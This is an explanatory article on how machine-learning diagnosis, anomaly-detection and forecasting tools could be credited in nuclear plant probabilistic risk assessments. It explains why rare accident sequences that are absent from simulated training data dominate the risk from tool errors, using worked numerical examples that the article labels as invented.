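# Crediting AI tools in nuclear plant risk assessment when rare accidents differ from their training data

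## Plant risk models and the AI tools that might be credited in them

Nuclear engineers and regulators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a power plant might suffer a serious accident. A PRA lists the ways an accident can begin, follows each one through the successes and failures of equipment and people, and estimates how often each outcome would occur. Since the 1990s, researchers have built machine-learning tools for nuclear plants, including programs that use instrument readings to flag abnormal behaviour, identify the accident under way, or forecast temperatures and pressures. If such a tool makes operators less likely to err, the plant's owner may want the PRA to show a lower risk. But developers train these tools mostly on data from normal operation and simulated accidents, while the PRA would rely on them in rare accidents that may look quite different.

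In experiments at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, Kim, Chae and Koo trained neural networks to tell apart three accidents in a pressurized-water reactor (*Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, 2024). In this type of reactor, one water circuit cools the core and passes its heat to a second circuit, which makes steam. In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a pipe in the first circuit breaks. In a steam generator tube rupture (SGTR), coolant leaks from the first circuit into the second. In a main steam line break (MSLB), steam escapes from the second circuit. All the data came from a simulator of a 900-megawatt plant, and each example held five minutes of 19 signals, including coolant temperature, steam flow and radiation in the containment building. The team built nine networks, each trained without one of the three accidents. Every network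 scored 100% on the accident types it had been trained on.

Suppose a steam line breaks and the network was trained only on LOCA and SGTR examples. An ordinary classifier has one output per accident type in its training data, and the outputs always add up to 100%, so it labels the steam line break a LOCA or an SGTR. Neural networks also tend to put nearly all the probability on a single class, as Kim and colleagues point out, so the wrong label can look as certain as a right one. The perfect test score does not reflect this problem, because the test examples came from the same accident types as the training examples.

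Yang and Kim (2019), in *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, ran a similar test on the same simulator. They trained a network on 40 LOCA runs and 12 SGTR runs, then gave it a 900-square-centimetre steam line break. The diagnosis kept changing during the accident, whereas for a LOCA it had stayed stable. A crew might well take a changing diagnosis as a warning, but they would get no such warning from a steady wrong one, and it is hard to know beforehand which an accident outside the training data will produce.

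### How a risk assessment works

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its first plant probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), analysts first choose the outcome to measure, which for a power plant is damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They then list the initiating events, which are disturbances such as a broken pipe or a loss of off-site power, and estimate how many times a year each will happen. For each event, they work out which combinations of further failures lead to core damage and how probable each combination is.

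An event tree lays out those combinations. For example, if the main feedwater pumps stop in a pressurized-water reactor, the steam generators no longer receive the water that carries heat away. The reactor shuts down automatically, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat that must be removed. The auxiliary feedwater system should start and refill the steam generators. If it fails, the operators can still cool the core by "feed and bleed," which means pumping water into the reactor and letting the heated coolant out through relief valves. If all other systems are left out, the tree has three paths, each of which is an accident sequence.

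| Sequence | Auxiliary feedwater | Operators' feed and bleed | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Not needed | Safe shutdown |
| 2 | Fails | Succeeds | Safe shutdown |
| 3 | Fails | Fails | Core damage |

The frequency of sequence 3 is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path. In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses feedwater once in ten years, its auxiliary system fails once in 10,000 demands, and its operators fail once in ten attempts. The sequence then has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 per year, or one core damage event in a million years of operation. The operators' failure probability is conditional on the plant having already lost both feedwater systems, so it does not describe how crews perform on an ordinary day.

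Core damage frequency is the sum of such results over all sequences that end in core damage. The NRC's 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines core damage as the onset of harm to the core serious enough that a release could affect public health, even if the fuel has not melted. A Level 1 PRA stops at this point. A Level 2 PRA also estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and a Level 3 PRA adds estimates of the health effects and economic losses.

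Real trees have more branches but the same shape. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) includes a simplified tree for a break three to eight inches wide in a coolant pipe of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Its branches show whether high-pressure and low-pressure pumps inject water, and whether they can later recirculate it. Three of the six sequences end in success and account for 99.87% of the probability. The other three end in core melt and account for the remaining 0.13% of the probability and all of the risk.

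The failure probabilities come from two further kinds of analysis. For equipment, analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system's failure down into failures of its pumps, valves and power supplies, for which failure data exist. For people, they use human reliability analysis to identify the actions a crew might get wrong and estimate a human error probability for each from data, models or expert judgment. The estimate depends on factors such as training, procedures and the conditions the crew would face. The NRC separates errors of omission, where the crew fails to do something required, from errors of commission, where it does something wrong or unnecessary. Having no diagnosis makes errors of omission more likely, and a mistaken diagnosis can lead to either kind.

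A human error probability also has an uncertainty range, which analysts often express as an error factor, the 95th percentile of the estimate divided by its median. If the median is 0.01 and the error factor is 5, the analysts think there is a 5% chance that the true value exceeds 0.05. Any number proposed for an AI tool would need a similar range, with reasons for its width.

### What credit means

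Credit is the reduction in estimated risk that analysts include in a PRA because they expect a system, tool or human action to work. In the feedwater example, removing feed and bleed from the tree would make every failure of auxiliary feedwater a core damage event and raise the frequency of core damage from one in a million years to one in 100,000. That tenfold difference is the credit for the operators' action. The NRC added credit to its Level 3 PRA of a two-unit reference plant when it updated the model to include a newer shutdown seal for the coolant pumps and the industry's set of backup strategies, known as FLEX. The update lowered the estimated risk to the public.

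Engineers have faced a version of the AI problem before with ordinary hardware. Manufacturers qualify safety equipment by showing that it withstands the heat, pressure, humidity and radiation of a design-basis accident, which the plant must be designed to handle. A severe accident, in which the core is damaged, can be harsher. The NRC notes that the two sets of conditions are likely to differ, and that a PRA may or may not credit the equipment with continuing to run for many hours. So a successful test supports crediting the equipment only to the extent that the test conditions resemble the accident. Engineers can name and measure the conditions that matter for a pump, but it is much less clear what resemblance should mean for a neural network with dozens of inputs.

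An AI tool could be credited in two ways. If operators read its output and then decide what to do, the tool enters the PRA through the human error probability, and analysts have to argue that crews fail less often with the tool than without it. *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents* (Najar and Wang, 2026) gives this kind of benefit as the purpose of its models, which use measurements of radioactive substances. If the output instead starts a pump or opens a valve directly, the tool needs its own place in the event tree or fault tree, with its own probability of failure on demand. In both cases, analysts also have to account for the harm the tool could do, since a confident wrong label could lead a crew to skip an action it would otherwise have taken.

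Using AI to build a PRA is different from crediting an AI tool in one. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models and 44 text patterns to sort written records of initiating events that occurred while reactors were shut down. Yu and colleagues fit a machine-learning model to 59 simulated pipe breaks to find the conditions that would make the fuel hottest. Analysts can check results like these before putting any number into the risk model. The rest of the discussion concerns tools that a plant would use during an accident, when the crew has no time for such checks.

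### Three kinds of tool

In a survey for the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory lists the diagnosis and prognosis of faults and accidents among the main possible uses of AI in operating plants (Ma, Bao and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). A later review for the Swedish regulator adds anomaly detection and decision support, and names validation across different scenarios and conditions as a key challenge (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*). The tools that matter most for accident risk are anomaly detectors, accident diagnosis classifiers and forecasting models.

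An anomaly detector takes in current plant readings and returns a score or an alarm. Developers often train it on normal operation alone, because they have few examples of anything else. Bae, Shin and Lee (2024) give that reason in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Detection of Manipulation Attacks*, which deals with cyberattacks that falsify plant data. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises the alarm. Operators, maintenance staff or security staff would act on it. The alarm shows only that the readings differ from the training data, so a harmless manoeuvre that the developers left out of that data could also set it off.

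An accident diagnosis classifier takes a series of recent plant readings and returns the name of an accident, usually with a probability for each candidate. Its users are control room operators, who must find the cause of a disturbance under time pressure while many alarms sound at once. Yang and Kim's classifier uses 52 plant parameters, chosen with the plant's procedures in mind. Some tools give more detail, such as the one in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022), which estimates where a coolant pipe has broken and how large the hole is. A classifier may also depend on other monitoring to detect a problem first. SCOPE, a diagnosis tool presented in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), is meant to start only after a reactor trip (an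 automatic shutdown) or an alarm.

A forecasting model uses the plant's recent history to predict quantities such as temperature and pressure. Emergency teams could use the forecast to judge how long they have before they must act. *Data-driven fault diagnosis in nuclear power plant(NPP) utilizing CNN-based Bi-LSTM models*, which concerns severe accidents, identifies two weaknesses of existing methods. Errors accumulate over long forecasts when a model uses each predicted value as an input for the next. Many models also omit what operators do during the forecast period, although opening one valve can change the course of an accident. The paper's proposed framework classifies the fault before forecasting.

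Hardly any of the training data for accidents come from real plants. Lee, Lee and Kim (2022), in *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning*, call the lack of actual plant data the most critical problem in applying AI to tasks such as accident diagnosis. Developers use simulators and system codes instead. A system code, such as MAAP or RELAP5, is a program that calculates from physical laws how water, steam and heat move through a plant during an accident. The pipe-break tool just mentioned drew on a Chinese code called ARSAC, which solves separate mass, momentum and energy equations for the liquid and the steam, six in all. It can therefore represent the two moving at different speeds and having different temperatures, as they do when coolant boils and rushes out of a break.

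Codes simplify the physics they simulate. The one that Yu and colleagues used divides the core too coarsely to capture local hot spots, so they set their temperature limit at 600 °C instead of the 1,200 °C that analysts would typically allow. PRA analysts also use codes to decide how much equipment must work for a sequence to end safely. If the same code supplies a tool's training data, its test data and the success criteria in the PRA, comparing them will not reveal a flaw in the code's physics.

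### How conditions can differ from the training data

The training distribution is the population of plant conditions from which a tool's training examples came. It covers which conditions can occur and how often. Distribution shift is any difference between that population and the conditions in which the tool is used. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike those the training distribution would produce. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) applies the term to scenarios or classes that were absent from a model's training.

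Let x be the instrument readings and y the true state of the plant, such as "normal" or "LOCA". The training distribution gives each pair a probability P(x, y). This equals P(x) × P(y | x), the probability of the readings times the probability of the plant state given those readings. It also equals P(y) × P(x | y). A shift can change any of these factors.

A new power level changes the distribution of the inputs, P(x). The diagnosis tool in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) works from 26 variables, and all of its simulated scenarios ran at 100% power. At 60% power the steam and feedwater flows start from lower values, so even a familiar pipe break begins from readings that the training data lacked. A full-scope PRA models low power and shutdown separately from full power because the plant responds differently in each. *Accident diagnosis algorithm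 with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* notes that diagnosis is also harder while a plant is raising its power, because systems behave in more varied ways and some may be unavailable. Statisticians call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift, but a power change usually also alters how a given break affects the readings.

The accidents may stay the same while their relative frequencies, P(y), change. This is almost certain to happen when the training data are simulated. In the data just described, the 20 simulated LOCAs supply 17,200 one-second records and normal operation only 3,300, although a real plant spends nearly all its time in normal operation. Kim and colleagues had 465 examples of tube rupture and 1,116 of steam line break because they simulated more sizes and locations of steam line break. Suppose some set of readings is equally probable under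 both accidents. A classifier that reproduced the training proportions would give the steam line break a probability of 1,116 ÷ (1,116 + 465), or 71%, regardless of how often either accident happens at a plant. The training proportions can determine the diagnosis when the readings are ambiguous, but they hardly matter when the readings clearly distinguish the two accidents.

Sensor drift changes the relation between readings and plant state, P(y | x). For example, if the level gauge on the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, drifts until it reads five points too high, a reading of 50% means the tank is only 45% full. The rule fitted in training no longer holds, but a check on the inputs alone might miss the problem because the readings still look ordinary. Modifying the plant can have the same effect, such as installing larger steam generators that respond more slowly to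 a loss of feedwater. The SCOPE article lists drift, recalibration, plant ageing and operator interventions among the ways a real plant can depart from simulated data. Moving from simulator to plant may itself change this relation from the first day of use.

Last, the plant may enter a state for which the training data had no label, as with the steam line break that Yang and Kim withheld. Compound faults also belong here, because a tube rupture together with a steam line break may resemble neither accident alone. The main test of SCOPE addressed this case. SCOPE was trained on four accident families, the three already described plus feedwater line breaks. Every other category in the data set was held back, including moderator dilution, in which the boron that damps the nuclear reaction is slowly diluted. More training examples of the known accidents would not fix this kind of shift, because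 a standard classifier can only output labels it was trained on.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Whether a shift does any harm depends partly on where the new case falls relative to the training examples. Interpolation means estimating between those examples, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. Kim and colleagues simulated LOCAs with openings of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 square centimetres. A 22-square-centimetre break in the same pipe would require interpolation, and the readings would probably fall between those for 20 and 25. A 100-square-centimetre break would require extrapolation. As the same team observes, most AI models are much better at interpolation. Training adjusts a network until it fits the examples, which keeps errors small between closely spaced ones. Far from the examples, curves that fit them equally well can give very different estimates, and the training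 data provide no way to tell which is right.

Whether a case lies between training examples is easy to picture for break size, which is a single number, but not for 19 signals over five minutes. A 22-square-centimetre break at half power lies inside the training range for size but outside it for power, and a combination of readings can be new even when each reading is familiar on its own. Accident types also don't fall along a single scale. The readings from an accident type missing from the training data may lie between those of two known types, where a classifier interpolates smoothly but still returns the wrong type.

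## Why the value of a tool depends on rare sequences

A wrong output from an AI tool adds to a plant's risk only if the plant gets into the accident in question and the error does harm there. A PRA can express this with three numbers for each accident sequence in which the crew or the plant uses the tool. Let f be how many times a year the plant reaches the point in the sequence where the tool is needed. Let p be the probability that the tool's output is wrong in that sequence, and c the probability that a wrong output leads to core damage that a right one would have prevented. The core damage frequency that the tool's failures cause is then a sum over sequences:

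risk from tool failure = Σ (f × c × p)

For most disturbances, c is tiny. In an ordinary reactor trip, the control rods drop, the pumps start automatically, and a crew that misdiagnoses the event still has time and other instruments to correct the mistake. But c rises as equipment fails and fewer ways to cool the core remain.

### Two averages of the same failure probability

Developers usually report how often a tool is right on a test set. If w is the share of the test examples that comes from each sequence, the failure rate they measure is Σ (w × p). A PRA needs an average of the same values of p, but with each sequence weighted by f × c:

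risk-weighted failure probability = Σ (f × c × p) ÷ Σ (f × c)

Even if the test set matches real use perfectly, so that w is proportional to f, the two averages agree only if p and c are uncorrelated, meaning that the tool is no more likely to fail where its failures do the most harm. This is unlikely for a tool that learned from examples, because the sequences with a high c are those in which several things have already gone wrong, and such combinations are rare or absent in the training data.

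An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the averages can be. Suppose a crew consults a diagnosis tool in three sequences. The common one is an ordinary reactor trip, the uncommon one is a steam generator tube rupture, and the rare one is a tube rupture with further failures. The last three columns count what would happen in a million years of operation.

| Sequence | f (per year) | c | p | Uses of the tool | Wrong outputs | Core damage events they cause |
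|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Uncommon | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Rare | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 101,010 | 124 | 2.2 |

The tool is wrong 124 times in 101,010 uses, or about once in 800. If it were wrong every time, it would cause 15.1 core damage events in the million years (0.1 + 10 + 5). Its actual errors cause 2.2, so its risk-weighted failure probability is 2.2 ÷ 15.1, or about 15%. An analyst who entered "once in 800" in the PRA would calculate 0.0185 core damage events and understate the risk by a factor of about 120. The rare sequence accounts for four of the 124 wrong outputs but 91% of the core damage.

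This mistake is easy to make because analysts normally assign a failure one probability in a fault tree and use it in every sequence where that failure appears. To avoid it, they have to split the tool's failure into separate events and have some evidence for the probability of each.

If a simulated test set held equal numbers of runs from the three sequences, the measured failure rate would be 14%, which is close to the right answer only by chance. If the developers left out the rare sequence because they had not thought of it, the measured rate would be about 1%, roughly 14 times too low. Adding more runs of the other two sequences would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

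For a standard classifier with no label for the rare accident, the failure probability p in that sequence would be 1 rather than 40%. This would raise the risk-weighted failure probability from 15% to 34%.

The imaginary tool still deserves some credit. If having no tool were as bad as having one that is always wrong, the tool would reduce this part of the risk about sevenfold, from 15.1 events to 2.2. But based on the test result, the analyst would have claimed an 800-fold reduction.

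In the example, the rare sequence dominates the risk because the tool is 20 times more likely to fail in it. If the tool failed equally often in every sequence, the uncommon sequence would supply two-thirds of the risk, because its f × c is larger than the rare sequence's. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make a sequence important. Some sequences are also too rare to matter individually. Since c and p cannot exceed 1, a sequence that occurs once in ten billion years cannot add more than one core damage event in ten billion years, however often the tool fails. Many such sequences together might still matter, but analysts do not have to examine every conceivable accident individually.

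### How often the accidents happen

Real plants have supplied very few examples of the accidents that diagnosis tools are meant to recognise. In *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Johnson and Ma (2023) counted the events that led to unplanned reactor trips at American plants from 1988 to 2022. The fleet accumulated 3,125 reactor critical years in that period, 2,077 of them in pressurized-water reactors. A reactor critical year is a full year's worth of hours with one reactor running.

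| Initiating event | Events, 1988–2022 | Events, 2013–2022 | Estimated frequency per reactor critical year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transient (pressurized-water reactors) | 1,971 | 283 | 0.43 |
| Loss of off-site power | 91 | 17 | 0.029 |
| Loss of feedwater | 223 | 25 | 0.022 |
| Loss of a vital AC power bus | 17 | 4 | 0.0063 |
| Steam generator tube rupture (pressurized-water reactors) | 3 | 0 | 0.0018 |
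| Very small LOCA | 5 | 0 | 0.00095 |

Johnson and Ma based each estimated frequency on a period, ending in 2020, in which the rate looked stable, so the frequencies do not equal the events divided by the years. For the rarest events, they used a formula that adds half an event to the count. Three tube ruptures in 1,962 reactor critical years therefore give 3.5 ÷ 1,962, or 0.0018 a year. At that rate, a plant that ran for 60 years would have about a one in ten chance of a tube rupture.

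General transients are trips that do not directly affect the systems that remove decay heat, so a wrong diagnosis would probably do the least harm in these events. They make up most of the record. Of the fleet's 41 initiating events in 2022, 34 were general transients, five were losses of feedwater and two were losses of the condenser that normally takes the plant's waste heat. A diagnosis tool's performance in those events would have revealed almost nothing about how well it diagnoses tube ruptures or pipe breaks. The study's 16 categories include no pipe break larger than a very small LOCA, and steam line breaks have no category of their own.

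Small counts also make the frequencies uncertain. For loss of off-site power, which happened 91 times, the 5% and 95% confidence bounds differ by a factor of 1.4. For loss of a vital DC power bus, which happened twice, they differ by a factor of about 18. So in the sum of f × c × p, the terms with the least certain p often have an uncertain f as well.

Whole accident sequences are even rarer than the events that start them. When a plant loses off-site power, its emergency diesel generators should start. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, recorded 136 failures in 61,363 attempts to start one, and estimated a failure probability of 0.0022. Multiplying this by the frequency of losing off-site power, 0.029 per reactor year, shows that a plant would lose off-site power and have one particular generator fail to start about once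 in 16,000 reactor years. If the plant had two generators that failed independently, it would lose off-site power and have both fail to start about once in seven million reactor years.

Generators do not fail independently, though, because they share designs, maintenance crews and operating conditions. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.0138 as the current industry figure for the fraction of failures during running that affect both diesel generators in a pair. If roughly the same fraction applied to failures to start, the double failure would happen about once in a million reactor years. The American fleet, which ran for 86 reactor critical years in 2022, would have one about every 11,000 years.

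The failure data for the generators are good because plants can start a diesel on any ordinary day. Off-site power was lost only 91 times in 35 years, so nearly all of those 61,363 starts must have had other causes. No plant can cause a real tube rupture to test whether a diagnosis tool recognises it. Developers can test the tool on simulated ruptures, but they would still need to establish whether the simulator is accurate and how many tests are needed to demonstrate a low failure probability.

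### Where the risk of real events has been concentrated

The NRC also estimates how close real events came to core damage. For an initiating event, it calculates a conditional core damage probability, the probability that the core would have been damaged given what happened at the plant. Unlike c, this probability includes every route to core damage, not only those that start with a tool's mistake. It still shows whether a few events account for most of the risk.

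*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers the 74 events and equipment problems from 2015 to 2024 that the NRC classed as precursors to core damage. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Both were losses of off-site power with a probability of core damage of at least one in 10,000. When South Texas Unit 1 lost off-site power in July 2024, the probability was about four in a million, at least 25 times lower. The same initiating event can therefore be nearly harmless or very serious, depending on the design of the plant and what else fails. A tool could handle 73 of the 74 precursors correctly and still fail on one of the two that contributed most of the risk.

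These probabilities come from the NRC's plant models, because none of the events damaged a core. They support the claim that risk is concentrated in a few sequences, to the extent that the models are right about what would have followed. They also suggest that "rare" should refer to the whole sequence, because loss of off-site power is one of the more familiar events on the list, and a developer who collected many examples of it might wrongly conclude that the training data included the dangerous cases.

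### Importance measures

PRA analysts have standard measures of how much the estimated risk depends on one item, such as a pump or an operator action. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the core damage frequency that comes from sequences in which the item fails. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the core damage frequency would rise if the item always failed. If R is the estimated core damage frequency, R₀ its value when the item never fails and R₁ its value when the item always fails, then:

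Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) ÷ R

risk achievement worth = R₁ ÷ R

American nuclear plants that classify equipment by safety significance commonly treat a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005 or a risk achievement worth above 2 as a sign that an item is significant to safety.

Suppose that the plant in the invented example also has ten core damage events per million years from causes unrelated to the tool. R₀ is then 10, R is 12.2 and R₁ is 25.1. The tool has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 18% and a risk achievement worth of 2.1, so it exceeds both thresholds. If the analysts instead use the test result of one failure in 800 for every sequence, R drops to 10.02 and the Fussell-Vesely importance drops to 0.18%, which is below the threshold. The risk achievement worth hardly changes, rising from 2.1 to 2.5.

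Risk achievement worth is more robust because R₁ assumes that the tool always fails, so analysts can calculate it without knowing how reliable the tool is. When nobody can defend an estimate of the tool's failure probability, risk achievement worth is the better guide to whether the plant would depend on the tool. But it doesn't show how much credit the tool deserves, because that depends on p.

The sequences also rank differently on the two measures. Failure in the rare sequence has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 16%, against 1.6% for the uncommon one, so making the tool more reliable would reduce risk most in the rare sequence. The risk achievement worth is 1.25 for the rare sequence and 1.8 for the uncommon one, so risk would rise most if the tool stopped working in the uncommon sequence. Neither value reaches 2, although the value for the tool as a whole does. Analysts should split the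 tool's failure by sequence, but they have to set all the parts to certain failure together when they calculate the tool's risk achievement worth. Otherwise, they may conclude that the tool is unimportant.

### Tools that matter in frequent events

The argument so far applies to tools used after an accident has begun. A tool can also reduce risk by preventing initiating events, for example by warning that a feedwater pump is wearing out before it fails and the reactor trips. The frequency of an accident sequence is proportional to the frequency of its initiating event, so preventing a quarter of the trips would remove a quarter of the core damage frequency from sequences that begin with a trip. That includes the part from the rarest combinations of later failures, which the tool would not need to recognise.

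Industry data suggest that this route can matter a great deal. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) describes a calculation with NRC models of six common plant types. The institute replaced current initiating event frequencies and equipment data with older NRC figures and compared the results. The lower event frequencies alone had reduced core damage frequency by an average factor of 3.0, with a range of 1.8 to 4.9. More reliable equipment had reduced it by a factor of 2.1. Unplanned reactor trips had fallen about sixfold since the late 1980s. The institute represents the industry and has an interest in such a result, but it used the regulator's models and data. Because the calculation changed the frequencies of all initiating events at once, it does not show how much of the benefit came from fewer ordinary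 trips.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary trips contribute modestly to the risk of core damage. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant caused a reactor trip and cut the off-site supply to one set of safety equipment. Hunter lists a conditional core damage probability of six in a million for the event. Most trips are milder, but even if all of them were this serious, 0.43 general transients a year would contribute about 2.6 core damage events per million years. Preventing a quarter of the transients would prevent 0.65 of those events. The three pressurized-water designs in the Nuclear Energy Institute calculation have total core damage frequencies of 13 to 21 per million years, so the reduction would be 3% to 5% at most. The owner would also benefit from losing fewer days of generation.

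Bui and colleagues are developing a way to calculate both benefits for AI-driven predictive maintenance, in which a model estimates when components will fail so that staff can repair them beforehand. Their test case is a simplified plant where cracks in the pipes connected to pumps can interrupt electricity production and trigger a transient. One part of the analysis passes the results to a PRA, and another estimates lost production. They have not yet reported numerical results on risk.

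Preventive tools avoid much of the mismatch because they work during normal operation, the source of most of their training data. Plants can also count the trips that still occur, but detecting an improvement this way is slow. At current rates, American pressurized-water reactors together would have about 24 general transients a year, and a reduction of a quarter would lower that to 18. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take about five years of records before the change and five years after it, or more than 200 years on each side for a single plant.

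Maintenance tools can also affect rare sequences by making safety equipment less likely to fail when needed in an accident. In a simulation of two diesel generators, Bui and colleagues found that the probability of an imperfect repair was the largest source of uncertainty in how often both would fail together. A tool that helped staff find bad repairs could reduce the risk from a loss of off-site power without having to interpret such an event. But it would need examples of the faults it was meant to catch, and these can also be scarce. Only one of the 52 generator failures in the study's historical data came from the pipe coupling that the team simulated.

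## What the tools are trained on and how they perform when conditions change

A tool that monitors equipment during normal operation can be trained on years of plant records, but most of them come from a plant at or near full power. When power drops, perhaps because the grid needs less electricity, the readings move to levels that are rare in the training data, and the tool may raise false alarms. *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions* (Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the usual response is to turn the tool off when power falls below some threshold. This prevents the false alarms, but the tool then misses any real fault that develops before the plant returns to full power.

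### Anomaly detectors during power changes

The same team, most of whom work at Idaho National Laboratory, looked for ways to train a detector on plentiful full-power data and a little data from other power levels. Instead of using plant data, they simulated a chain of four masses joined by springs and dampers. Runs in which one mass stayed still represented full power, and runs in which all four moved represented a power change. Each detector could learn from a year of "full-power" data and up to a year of "power-change" data, and the team then tested it on eight more years of simulated power changes.

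The detectors were scored on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of anomalous readings that set off an alarm. When precision is plotted against recall for every alarm threshold, the area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and would be about 0.2 for random guessing on this data. Good detectors reached only about 0.8, because every anomaly grew slowly from zero and was invisible at the start.

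Farber and colleagues tried four adjustments. The first weights each training example by 1 ÷ p(x), where p(x) is how common such readings are in the training data, so that rare conditions count for more. In one data set, power-change readings made up 1% of the data and received 5.4% of the weight. The second fits one model to the full-power data and another to the first model's errors during power changes, then adds their outputs. The third, for autoencoders, keeps the compression half of the network unchanged after full-power training and retrains the rest. The fourth finds the patterns in which readings normally vary at full power and during power changes, then checks for variation outside those patterns.

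The results depended heavily on whether the springs were linear, with force proportional to stretch. With linear springs, the team's three adjustments scored about 0.8 after learning from 0.1% of the power-change data, or about nine hours. A detector trained on power changes alone needed ten to twenty times as much data. With slightly nonlinear springs, the neural networks did no better than random guessing until they had about 10% of the data, or more than five weeks. Simpler linear methods did better when data were scarce, scoring roughly 0.4 to 0.56, but improved little with more data.

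Weeks of spring data can't be converted directly into weeks of plant data. But reactors are also strongly nonlinear, for example when water starts to boil, so the result suggests that a neural network may need a good deal of data from any new condition before its full-power training becomes useful. A plant that often changes power can collect that data for different power levels, but not for rare events such as tube ruptures.

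*Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients* (Yun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by transferring only some of the features learned at full power. Two members of the Idaho team worked on it. The method outperformed two other transfer methods across different amounts of power-change data. This test also used synthetic data, so neither study shows how well a detector would work during power changes at a real plant.

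The Idaho team also considered continually retraining the detector on the most recent readings, which would let it adapt when the plant moved to a new power level. They rejected the idea partly because the detector might learn to treat a slowly growing fault as normal before the fault became large enough to notice.

### An open set of simulated accidents

For a long time, most research groups trained their diagnosis tools on private sets of simulated accidents that others could not check. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2022) published a shared dataset, NPPAD, in *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants*. They generated it with PCTRAN, a desktop simulator first released in 1985, set up to model a pressurized-water reactor with three coolant loops. A script started the simulated plant at 100% power, triggered an accident after 20 seconds and recorded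 readings every ten seconds, for an average of about 4,000 seconds. The 1,217 runs took more than 1,350 hours on an ordinary computer.

The data set covers normal operation and 17 types of accident or disturbance.

| Group | Types | What varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaks | Hot leg, cold leg, letdown line | Size of the leak |
| Steam generator tube ruptures | Generator A, generator B | Size, as a percentage of one fully ruptured tube |
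| Breaks in the second circuit | Steam line inside containment, steam line outside containment, feedwater line | Size of the break |
| Changes to the nuclear reaction | Rod withdrawal, rod insertion, moderator dilution | Extent of the change |
| Loss of electrical load | Load rejection | Share of the load lost |
| Others | Loss of AC power, loss of coolant flow, turbine trip, failure to shut down after a disturbance, spark that ignites hydrogen | No severity setting |

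Qi and colleagues give the total number of runs but not the number for each type. Twelve types have a severity setting and the others have little to vary, so those twelve probably supply nearly all the runs, at about 100 each. If so, the data set contains far more moderator dilutions than turbine trips, although turbine trips are much more common at real plants.

The most important omission from NPPAD is accidents in which the plant's safety systems also fail. Whether any accident in the data set would damage the core depends on whether those systems work, but there are too many combinations of failures to simulate. The closest the data set comes to including one is a failure to shut down after a disturbance. In the invented example from the previous section, NPPAD would include the tube rupture but not the tube rupture with further failures, which accounted for 91% of the core damage caused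 by the tool's mistakes. A perfect score on NPPAD would therefore provide no evidence of how a tool performs on the sequences that matter most to a PRA.

The data set also covers a limited range of break sizes, expressing the size of a main coolant pipe break as a percentage of 100 square centimetres. Qi and colleagues simulated a break of 2,300 square centimetres to check how PCTRAN handled a large LOCA. A classifier trained on the data set would have to extrapolate far beyond its training range to diagnose a break of that size.

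### How a simulation differs from a plant

PCTRAN runs quickly because its physics is simple. It represents the coolant as two regions, one of boiling water and steam and one of cooler liquid, and describes the nuclear reaction with a single neutron density for the whole core. Other simulators used for training are simplified in similar ways. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* uses data from a compact simulator built by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, and states that this one-dimensional model cannot reproduce every accident phenomenon.

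The evidence that PCTRAN is accurate is encouraging but limited. Qi and colleagues compared its output with measurements from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 and found that they matched well. But Unit 1 was a boiling-water reactor, while the data set simulates a pressurized-water reactor. The team also had few measurements to compare and had to assume some of the conditions. For the pressurized-water version, they simulated a load rejection and a large LOCA and checked that the readings changed as expected from physics. This kind of check can confirm that pressure falls and safety pumps start in the right order, but a neural network may rely on finer details, such as exactly how fast the pressure falls.

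They also cite an exercise in which PCTRAN reproduced the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did involve a pressurized-water reactor. In that accident, a relief valve stuck open and the instruments did not show it. The data set leaves out combinations like this.

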